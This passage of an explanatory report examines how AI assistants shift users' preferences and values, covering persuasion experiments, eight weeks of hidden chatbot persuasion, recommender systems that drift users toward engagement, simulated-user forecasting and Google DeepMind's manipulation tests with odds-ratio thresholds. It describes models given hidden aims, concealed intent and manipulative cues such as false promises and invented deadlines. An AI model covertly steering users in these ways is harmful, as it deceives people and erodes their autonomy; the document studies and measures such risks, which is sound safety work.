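In the last experiment, participants talked with an AI or a canvasser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, less than a third as much. The 95% interval for the canvassers' figure runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be quite different.

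Giving up money is stronger evidence of a preference than a rating, but here too beliefs could explain the change. The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, so people may have come to think the charity would use their money well without caring more about children. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. So a company can't use a shift in ratings to predict a change in behaviour.

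### How quickly the shifts fade

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In Lin's election study, about a third of the effect remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* reports the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment made a new decision about four and a half months after the first, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

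These figures suggest that shifts fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If a shift lost 60% of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The two sets of experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Still, researchers can't predict how much of a shift will remain after a year by measuring it after one month and assuming it will keep losing the same amount, or the same percentage, each month.

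In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot that pushed them towards stricter or more lenient judgements. Two weeks later, the shifts in both directions had not faded, and their effect sizes had grown. One explanation in the study is that chatbots can tailor their arguments to each person, although personal information added little in the political experiments. People may also have kept thinking about the dilemmas. However, an effect size can grow without any further shift if the answers become less spread out. The moral shifts may also have started to fade after the two-week follow-up.

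If a 5-point drop in concern in the privacy study faded at the same rate as these shifts in political attitudes, about 2 points would remain after a month and 0.7 after ten months. With 500 people in each group, the company couldn't detect a shift as small as 0.7 points.

But small lasting shifts can add up if the conversations continue. Suppose a user has a similar conversation every month, and each one lowers her concern by 5 points, of which 0.7 points last. After a year, the lasting shifts would total about 8 points. This assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which may be wrong, since she will have heard the arguments before. None of the experiments described here tested this by repeating the same open persuasion every month.

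### Eight weeks of unannounced argument

An AI system that people use every day could also influence them without announcing that it is trying to. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people, whom he randomly assigned to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them
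- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The 21 points are close to the 20.3 that Chen and colleagues found on immigration, so Kalla's participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade. The difference probably comes from how the hidden persuasion worked. A chatbot that tries to persuade only when a topic comes up may get few chances, because many people rarely discuss economic policy while getting help with emails or recipes. In the open conversation, every participant saw the whole argument. That conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its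 effect may have had less time to fade.

The average shift can't show how many people the hidden persuasion reached. If the topic came up for only a tenth of users and each of them shifted by 0.36 standard deviations, the average shift would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. A tiny shift in everyone could produce the same average. The difference matters to someone deciding whether the chatbot is safe, because in the first case it is highly persuasive whenever the topic comes up.

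A chatbot that hides its aim may also have to argue less forcefully. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products to people choosing what to buy. Labelling the sponsored products and telling people to expect promotion reduced the chatbot's success only slightly, and 55.5% of participants still chose one. When the researchers instructed the model to conceal its intent, 40.7% did.

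However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. The most likely explanation for both results is that people discount an argument when they know its purpose, but a persuader who doesn't need to hide that purpose can argue more directly and for longer, which can have a larger effect.

Participants in an open conversation might also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. That probably explains only a small part of the 0.36, since weak hints about these expectations moved answers much less in the experiments on demand effects. Hackenburg and colleagues add that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as an attempt to please researchers.

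Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is a good argument about topics that rarely come up, such as economic policy. But almost every conversation with an assistant involves how much to tell it and how far to rely on it. A user in the privacy study makes a small decision about privacy whenever she types something personal, so the assistant has many more chances to influence her on privacy than on economic policy.

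A lasting shift of 0.034 standard deviations would equal about five years of ordinary change, since people's attitudes in Lersch's long-running panels changed by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. However, with 3,160 people in three groups, an effect this small is hard to distinguish from zero, and it may have faded after the eight weeks.

### Choosing between people and AI

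The evidence closest to a preference is about whom people want to talk to. In the 28-day study run with OpenAI, researchers asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk to a human about personal issues, and whether they would choose an AI.

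| Daily topic | Would choose a human, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% | 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Non-personal | 83.1% | 81.6% | −1.5 |
| Difference | −0.5 | −9.3 | −8.8 |

Personal conversations therefore made people about 9 percentage points less likely to choose a human, compared with the same amount of conversation about other topics. Nobody had told ChatGPT to argue against human company, so the likely cause is the experience of confiding in it. A month with an assistant might change someone's concern for privacy in the same way.

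Shorter experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* help explain the shift. People recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked with a human.

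Most of the 25-point gap in preference for AI came from the people who talked with a human. Of these 415 people, about 62% had wanted an AI beforehand, and this share fell by almost 17 points after the conversation. They had found their human partner much less judgemental than they expected. Of the 529 people who talked with an AI, about 68% had wanted one beforehand, and their preferences hardly changed on average. The questions before and after were not quite the same, so the exact changes are uncertain, but comparing the AI group with people who had no conversation would probably have shown an effect much smaller than 25 points.

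Beliefs changed too. After talking with an AI, people thought it gave much better emotional support than they had expected, with an effect size of 0.91. People who initially preferred a human ended up rating the AI's support as highly as those who preferred an AI had rated it at the start. Their basic wish for a supportive listener may not have changed. The same could be true of the 28-day study, which gave people time to learn what ChatGPT was like.

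Whether a shift toward confiding in an AI matters depends on what people lose. Someone who has correctly learned that an AI listens well may be better off confiding in one. But if she confides in friends less often, her friendships may be weaker a year later, and asking whom she would choose to confide in can't measure that.

The shopping experiment came closer to testing what people wanted. After choosing a product, participants could keep it or take cash instead. Participants the chatbot had persuaded valued their choices at least as much as those who had chosen without being persuaded, so they weren't just agreeing with it to be polite. They may still have been misled about how good the products were.

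### Capacity and exposure

The table orders the main results by how much contact people had with the AI, from five minutes to eight weeks. Figures in different columns use different units, so they can't be compared directly.

| Study | Contact with the AI | Compared with | Points on a 0–100 scale | Percentage points of people | Other units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, short experiments | 5 minutes | Talking with a human | – | 25 more choose AI | – |
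| Lin and colleagues, US | About 6 minutes | Views before the chat | 3.9 towards Harris | – | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | About 9 minutes | No persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8 | – | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | About 10 minutes | Neutral chat | – | – | 21.3 pence of £1 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, attitudes | About 14 minutes | Neutral chat | 13 to 14 | – | – |
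| Chen and colleagues, immigration | One conversation | Unrelated video | – | 20.3 | – |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, month | 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Non-personal topics | – | 8.8 fewer choose a human | – |
| Kalla, open persuasion | One conversation after ordinary use | Ordinary chatbot | – | 21 | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Kalla, hidden persuasion | Eight weeks | Ordinary chatbot | – | 1 | 0.034 standard deviations |

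More time with an AI doesn't reliably mean a larger shift. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had far less effect than one open conversation. How much of the time is spent on the subject in question probably matters more, as the difference between personal and non-personal conversations also suggests.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it. Laboratory experiments mostly measure the second step, because the researchers pay people to receive the message. As a rough formula,

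average shift = share of people reached × average shift among those reached.

A chatbot that moves people by 10 points but reaches 2% of them shifts the population's average by 0.2 points.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is even harder. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is much smaller than the cost of generating text would suggest.

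In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if the experimental results carry over to the real world, the persuasive power of these models should already be visible there, because political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to them. He finds no evidence of it.

This is a reasonable challenge to predictions that AI will swing elections, but it is weaker evidence that AI isn't changing people at all, because outside an experiment there is usually no control group. If assistants lowered everyone's concern for privacy by 1 point in a year, nobody would notice without a careful comparison, and many people would attribute the change to broader social trends.

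The laboratory and field results are therefore compatible. Laboratory studies measure how much an AI can shift people's preferences when they give it a quarter of an hour of attention, and field studies show how often people give it that attention on a particular subject. An estimate of real-world shifts needs both. The gap between the two will change as people use AI for more of their lives, because a personal assistant already has its users' attention, while a campaign's chatbot has to attract it.

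### Deep values and longer periods

These studies covered policies, candidates, products, a charity and whom to talk to, but none measured value drift. The moral dilemmas come closest to values, but someone can judge a particular act more leniently and still care as much about honesty or loyalty as before. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to repeatedly measure a broad set of them, such as Schwartz's ten, and also check what people would give up for them.

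The studies also covered short periods. The longest intervention lasted eight weeks, and the longest follow-up was about ten months after a single conversation. People may use the same assistant for years, while its developer updates it and they come to trust it with more decisions. A slow shift could build up over that time, or people could get used to the assistant and become harder to influence.

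Most of the experiments also tested AI systems that researchers had told to persuade. These tests help researchers judge misuse, but an ordinary assistant may shift preferences without anyone intending it to, for example by repeatedly recommending what is convenient. Kalla's experiment used the ordinary chatbot as the baseline, so any shift the chatbot caused by itself would have appeared in every group and cancelled out. Everyone in the 28-day study talked with ChatGPT, so neither study can show how people would have changed over the same weeks without a chatbot.

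## Predicting shifts before an AI system is released

Measuring shifts in real people is slow. The long study in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* took 28 days of daily conversations, and the longest follow-up of a political conversation took ten months. A company that updates its assistant every few months might release the next version before it gets the results. A trial also exposes participants to the influence the company is worried about. Researchers have therefore tried to predict shifts from data they already have.

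### Learning how preferences move

The approach goes back to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, in which Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the systems that choose what appears in a feed. A platform has records of what it showed each user and what she picked. The method uses them in five steps:

1. Train a model to estimate a user's current preferences from everything she has seen and picked so far. Nobody can observe her preferences, so an estimate counts as good if it makes her actual next pick probable.
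2. Let the new recommender choose a feed for her.
3. Simulate her pick from that feed, using the estimated preferences.
4. Add the feed and the pick to her history, and estimate her preferences again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for as long as needed, then average over many simulated futures.

The first step needs a choice model, a formula that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues assumed that a version of the logit formula was correct. They argue that estimating preferences and how they change would be too difficult without some such assumption. A well-known method learns the formula from the same data, but it assumes that preferences change linearly, which they doubt is true of real users. Their own method still produced good estimates when they gave it a somewhat wrong formula, but the estimates got worse as the formula became less accurate.

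In the privacy study, the records might show which storage settings earlier versions of the assistant suggested and which ones users accepted.

### Safe shifts

A predicted shift isn't necessarily a bad one. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad shifts. They name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust, and flag systems that take users far from them. They propose two:

- no shift at all, so that the user keeps her starting preferences
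- natural preference shifts, which are the changes she would have gone through with a recommender that picks content at random

Ideally, a natural shift would be how a person's preferences changed if she could see all the content and decide freely what to think of it. A random feed is a rough substitute, but at least it isn't optimized for any goal.

The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ], summed over all time steps t.

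Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t with the new recommender, uₜ is her preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what they would have been under the safe shift. Items and preferences are both lists of numbers, and x · u is how much she values the item. E is the average over possible futures. The formula adds up how much more she values her picks than she would have if her preferences had changed only in the safe way.

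Suppose the assistant suggests permanent storage three weeks in a row, and the user accepts each time. Permanent storage is worth 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.8 according to her changing preferences, but 0.3 every week according to her starting preferences. The distance is the sum of the weekly differences, 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

Unlike the metrics for comparing rankings, this measure depends only on what she picked, and it can be negative. Both sets of preferences must also be on the same scale.

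### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They arranged types of content in a circle and represented each user's preferences as a direction on it. These preferences changed according to an adapted version of Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, drifting towards those the user expected to be easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

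A short-sighted recommender maximised engagement at each step, and a long-term one learned by trial and error to maximise total engagement. The table shows three valuations of the users' picks and their sum, with small differences due to rounding.

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By starting preferences | By preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
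| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users picked content that was worth nothing to them when judged by their starting preferences. Its distance from those preferences was 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57, compared with 3.72 for the short-sighted recommender.

The system in the last row was trained on the sum instead of on engagement alone, so its high sum is unsurprising. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The system's distance from the starting preferences was −0.93, which means that users would have liked their picks slightly more if their preferences hadn't changed.

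These scores use the simulated users' true preferences. A real company would have only the trained model's estimates, which were less accurate:

| Long-term recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained on the model's predictions | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalty, trained on the model's predictions | 15.52 | 15.15 |

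The estimates correctly placed both penalised systems far above the others but reversed the order of the two. The largest error was also the most dangerous kind for a safety check, because it made the worst system look more than twice as good as it was.

The test was also fairly easy because, in half of the training data, the recommender showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, which is close to the random feed that the model later had to simulate. A real platform may have few such records. Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the results would apply to real people.

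### A baseline for assistants

According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a 2024 paper extended this analysis from recommenders to AI systems that learn from rewards more generally. But the random feed has no obvious equivalent for an assistant, since random answers would be useless rather than neutral.

One alternative is to measure how people's preferences change in ordinary life. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named a planned experience, such as a trip, and rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues used this figure to set how often their simulated users change.

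Some of those changes were probably noise, and many participants may already have been using AI. Still, a simulated user who changes about as often as real people do is a more sensible baseline for an assistant than one who never changes.

### Predicting belief change from a conversation

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested whether language models can predict how far a conversation will move someone's beliefs. The 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, each chose an everyday question, such as whether companies can be trusted with personal data. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful, in four of the six conditions and was a neutral assistant in the other two.

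The researchers then gave four models the conversation, the statement and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. Guessing that nobody changed would have given an average error of 15.7 points, because that was the average absolute shift.

| Prediction by | Correlation with the actual change | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
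| Guessing "no change" | – | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |

Only GPT-4o clearly beat a guess of "no change", and by just 1.4 points. That guess is hard to beat because many people's preferences hardly shifted. The models look somewhat better on root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, with errors of 20.0 to 21.9 compared with about 22.5 for "no change". Giving the models the participant's background and personality made little difference.

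Shen and colleagues also tried several existing tools for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Almost none of the tools' scores were related to the size of the shift, and the strongest correlation was 0.14. A company therefore can't assume that an assistant whose messages look harmless will leave its users' beliefs unchanged.

Much of the 15.7-point average could be noise. In ratings like those of the privacy study, random error alone would produce an average absolute change of about 9 to 15 points, depending on how reliable the ratings are. The lower figure may be more realistic here, because people gave both ratings in one session and could remember the first. A repeat with 115 people and a different chatbot averaged 15.8 points, but noise would also produce similar averages both times. Some of the shift was real, however, since a harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant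 would move towards the harmful belief.

Noise can also make the predictions look better than they are. Because of regression to the mean, the first rating alone predicts part of the change. If the conversations had no effect and the ratings had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation between the first rating and the change would be

−√((1 − 0.7) / 2) ≈ −0.39.

A formula using only the first rating could then predict the change about as well as DeepSeek did. To show that a model's predictions use information from the conversation, researchers need to compare them with the predictions of such a formula.

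The study also predicted beliefs rather than preferences, and it used real people's past conversations. To predict shifts before anyone uses a new assistant, a company would have to simulate the users' side of the conversation too.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Language models can simulate users well enough for some purposes. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users with detailed profiles rated assistants for maths tutoring and document writing, and their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with those of real people. But rating an assistant is a different task from being changed by one, so this result doesn't show that simulated users can predict shifts in real people's preferences.

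Chen, Chen and Li's *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their views and publicly mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed the poster's view. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the real posters was only 0.08 to 0.18. The models agreed much more with one another, so getting the same answer from several simulators should not reassure a company that the answer is right.

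Simulated people can also give realistic answers but react to an intervention differently from real people. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small, older language models to simulate 59,508 participants from a climate experiment in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to real data, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about 9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions. Choosing the prompt that made individual answers most realistic increased the errors about effects in eight of nine cases.

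The simulated participants' actions also matched their beliefs too closely. Among real people, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with taking action, but in the simulations the correlation was as high as 0.75. A simulation like this could wrongly predict that users who rate privacy lower will also stop paying for it.

The choice of simulator can change which AI system looks most persuasive. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) ranked five leading models and a simple program that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. Two of the simulators used ordinary language models to play people, and the program ranked first out of six with one and second with the other. It ranked last with a third simulator, which tracked several related beliefs and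 updated them by a fixed rule. Any company that uses simulated people should include a deliberately bad persuader, because a simulation that ranks it near the top isn't measuring human persuasion.

### Forecasting the average directly

A forecaster can also predict the average result of a trial from its description, without predicting each user's result. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. For the 862 effects it forecast, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and an average error of 0.098. Its mean squared error was about half that of always guessing zero. The ranges the models gave were also fairly accurate, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

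This is much better than the models did at predicting individuals, partly because individual noise mostly cancels out in an average. An average error of 0.098 is about half the privacy study's effect of 0.2, so such a forecast could usefully warn of a shift that large. It would help little with an effect as small as the 0.034 that Kalla found for eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

Older models often got the size of an effect wrong. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including those from studies it couldn't have seen, but were systematically too large. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) also found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects more reliably than their size.

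Forecasts may be less accurate for a new assistant than for these studies. Most of the studies tested familiar kinds of intervention, such as messages or economic programmes, while a new assistant may influence people in ways no past study has covered. Carroll and colleagues' method has the same problem, because its model has to predict how users will react to feeds unlike any in its records.

Predictions about preferences are harder to check than most predictions. A company can compare predicted choices with real ones, but the same choices can result from different combinations of preferences and beliefs, so even perfect predictions of choices wouldn't confirm the predicted preferences.

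### Choosing what to test on people

The evidence supports using predictions to decide which systems to test on people first, if the company has checked its prediction method against earlier human trials. A small predicted shift isn't enough evidence to justify releasing a system without a trial.

Suppose the company has eight possible versions of its assistant but can test only three. It could test the two it predicts will most reduce people's concern for privacy, and one picked at random from the other six. It needs the random pick to discover harmful versions that its predictions missed. If that version shifts people as much as the other two, the company should stop relying on the predicted ranking.

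Predictions can also help plan the trial, but they tend to be too large, and the company should allow for this. If it expects an effect size of 0.3 and compares only final ratings, it will recruit about 175 people per group. If the true effect is 0.2, it needs about 390 per group, and the smaller trial could easily miss the shift.

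## Choosing a threshold for flagging value drift

A threshold specifies how large a measured shift must be to prompt action. If a company plans to review any assistant that lowers users' concern for privacy by more than 3 points, it has to choose that number and the scale before it sees the results. There is no agreed threshold for shifts in what people want. The closest working example is a manipulation test that Google DeepMind runs on its own models.

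### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant made one of three judgements:

- public policy: how far they supported a policy, from 0 to 100
- finance: how to split an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one
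- health: which of two food supplements they preferred, from 0 to 100

About a third of the participants then turned over six cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of this second group, the instructions also included using manipulative techniques. For the other half, they included only the goal and a rule against deceiving anyone.

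Everyone then repeated the judgement and could back it with money. In the policy task, US participants could give up some of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. In the finance task, they could stake an extra $1 on their chosen split, and might double it or lose half. In the health task, they could trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

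This design has two limits as a test for value drift. Participants in the finance task judged which split would earn the most over five years, so the task measured a belief more than a preference. Also, both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal, so nobody talked with an ordinary assistant. The study measures what Gemini can do when someone tells it to influence people. To look for drift, a company could keep the cards and the money, replace the persuasive instructions with its normal ones, and run the study for months.

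### Odds ratios

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. If 60 of 100 people change their minds after a chat, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5. If 40 of 100 do so after reading cards, the odds are 40/60 = 0.67. The odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean the chat made no difference.

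In the finance task, 327 of the 502 people who started on the opposite side to the manipulative Gemini switched to its side. Of the 435 people who started on the opposite side to their cards, 153 switched. The odds ratio is

(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 3.44.

The table gives the main odds ratios, all in comparison with the cards.

| Outcome | Instructions to Gemini | Finance | Public policy | Health |
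|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Manipulate | 3.44 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides | Goal only | 3.05 | 1.83 | 0.79 |
| Strengthened an existing view | Manipulate | 4.76 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| Strengthened an existing view | Goal only | 3.53 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Committed money | Goal only | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.02 |

In finance, the effects on money were much smaller than the effects on stated views, and outside finance they were too small to distinguish from zero. Participants could stake the bonus on whatever split they ended up with, so the money may reflect their confidence as much as which fund they had moved towards.

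An odds ratio is a poor threshold on its own because it depends heavily on the baseline. Among people whose view the manipulative Gemini could have strengthened, 59% became more convinced in the health task and 49% in the finance task. With the baseline cards, the figures were 58% for health, where the cards quoted invented reviews from focus groups, and 17% for finance. The odds ratios were therefore 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance. A company could lower its odds ratio without changing its assistant by writing more persuasive cards.

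The same odds ratio can also describe very different numbers of people. If 35% of the baseline group switch sides, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that 66% of the chatbot group do. With a baseline of 5%, it means 16%, and with a baseline of 90%, it means 97%. A threshold should therefore include the baseline rate and the difference in percentage points.

Results from one country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and the US, and in 22 of 24 comparisons they found a significant difference in how often people changed their views or acted.

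### What the midpoint hides

Participants had to cross the midpoint of 50 to count as switching sides, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 5 to 49 did not. They had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale to count as strengthening a view. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80, but someone who started at 90 had to reach only 95. People who moved away from Gemini's side counted the same as people who didn't move at all.

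Yes-or-no scoring makes results easy to explain, but it discards information. In the privacy study, the assistant group averaged 55 at the end and the other group averaged 60. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, about 42% of the assistant group and 34% of the other group end below 50, an odds ratio of about 1.4. To detect that difference by counting people below 50, the company would need about 640 people per group, compared with 390 if it used the ratings themselves.

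Midpoint scoring is most likely to miss shifts among people with strong views. Suppose a group of privacy campaigners averages 85, with a standard deviation of 10, and then falls to 80. Almost none of them cross 50, so the company would record almost no change, even though their average fell by as many points as that of ordinary users. Value drift concerns things people care about deeply, so many of them will start far from the midpoint. A threshold for flagging it should therefore use the average change in ratings, with counts of people reported alongside.

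### Manipulative techniques and their success

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often Gemini used any of eight manipulative cues, such as appealing to fear or guilt, making false promises or inventing a deadline. In the policy conversations, cues appeared in 30.3% of its responses when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

Cues did not reliably lead to shifts, so a company can't replace the human study by counting cues before release. On policy, the two versions of Gemini changed people's views by about the same amount, although one used cues more than three times as often. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's views and actions, while those that disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the media were more likely to change views. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed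 to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The counts are also uncertain. Another language model did the counting, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. On harder cases, it matched the judgement of ordinary people only 57% of the time. When a language model played the participant, cues appeared in 64.5% and 22.3% of responses, about twice as often as with real people. A limit on cues can't replace a limit on shifts, but it can still be useful because manipulation may be wrong even when it fails.

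### Company and legal thresholds

In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially".

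An alert threshold is set below the critical level and should give the company enough warning that no model reaches the critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives an example of this from cybersecurity. The model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. The company then tested it on 13 harder, more realistic challenges. It completed none of them, so the company concluded that it was below the critical level.

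Google DeepMind tested for manipulation in a study like the larger one, with 610 participants. It relied mainly on how much people's views and actions changed, rather than how often the model used manipulative cues. Gemini 3 Pro used more of these cues than its predecessor, but the company found no evidence that it was better at changing people's minds, and reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds".

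Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The company does not give the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close 3.6 came to it. In the larger study, which covered more subjects and countries, Gemini 3 Pro's highest ratio was 4.76, and outsiders can't tell whether that would have triggered an alert either.

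The highest of several odds ratios is also noisy, and it tends to be higher by chance when a company measures more outcomes. Even the finance result of 3.44, from 937 people, has a 95% interval from 2.63 to 4.51.

Google DeepMind may also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is reasonable when a threshold proves too cautious, but it lets a company change a limit that has become inconvenient. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Publishing the threshold and the reason for any change to it would answer part of that criticism.

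xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cyberattacks. Akbulut and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 measurements of how persuasive its models were, and the December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Rules for a model's behaviour are useful, but they don't set a limit on how much its users may change.

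As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that accompanies the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A 5-point fall in concern for privacy would therefore not be enough to show that an assistant had broken Article 5. A regulator would also need evidence of how the assistant had significantly harmed users or was likely to.

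Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore look for smaller effects, and argue that a small harm to each person can become a large one across a society. A company's internal threshold should be lower than the legal one because a study can demonstrate significant harm only after it has happened.

### Where the number could come from

Health researchers often start with the minimal important difference, the smallest change that matters to patients. They can estimate it by asking people whether they have changed. At the end of the month, the company could ask users how much more or less they care about privacy than before. If ratings fell by 8 points more among users who answer "a little less" than among those who answer "about the same", the threshold would be 8 points.

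This suits pain or tiredness better than value drift. A patient usually notices when pain gets worse, but a person whose values change gradually may not notice, and may misremember what she used to think. It is better to ask users before the study which changes they would want to know about. The company could describe several possible changes, such as choosing the private mode half as often.

A threshold can also be based on how much people's attitudes ordinarily change. In the long-running panels described earlier, attitudes changed by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On the privacy scale, that is 1.75 points in a decade, or less than 0.2 points in a year. Using one year's change as the threshold would be impractical, because detecting it would take about 160,000 people per group. Detecting ten years' change within a single month would take about 1,600 per group.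 However, ordinary change isn't necessarily harmless. A month's temporary fluctuation can also easily exceed a decade's lasting change, so a follow-up survey is needed to check whether the shift lasts.

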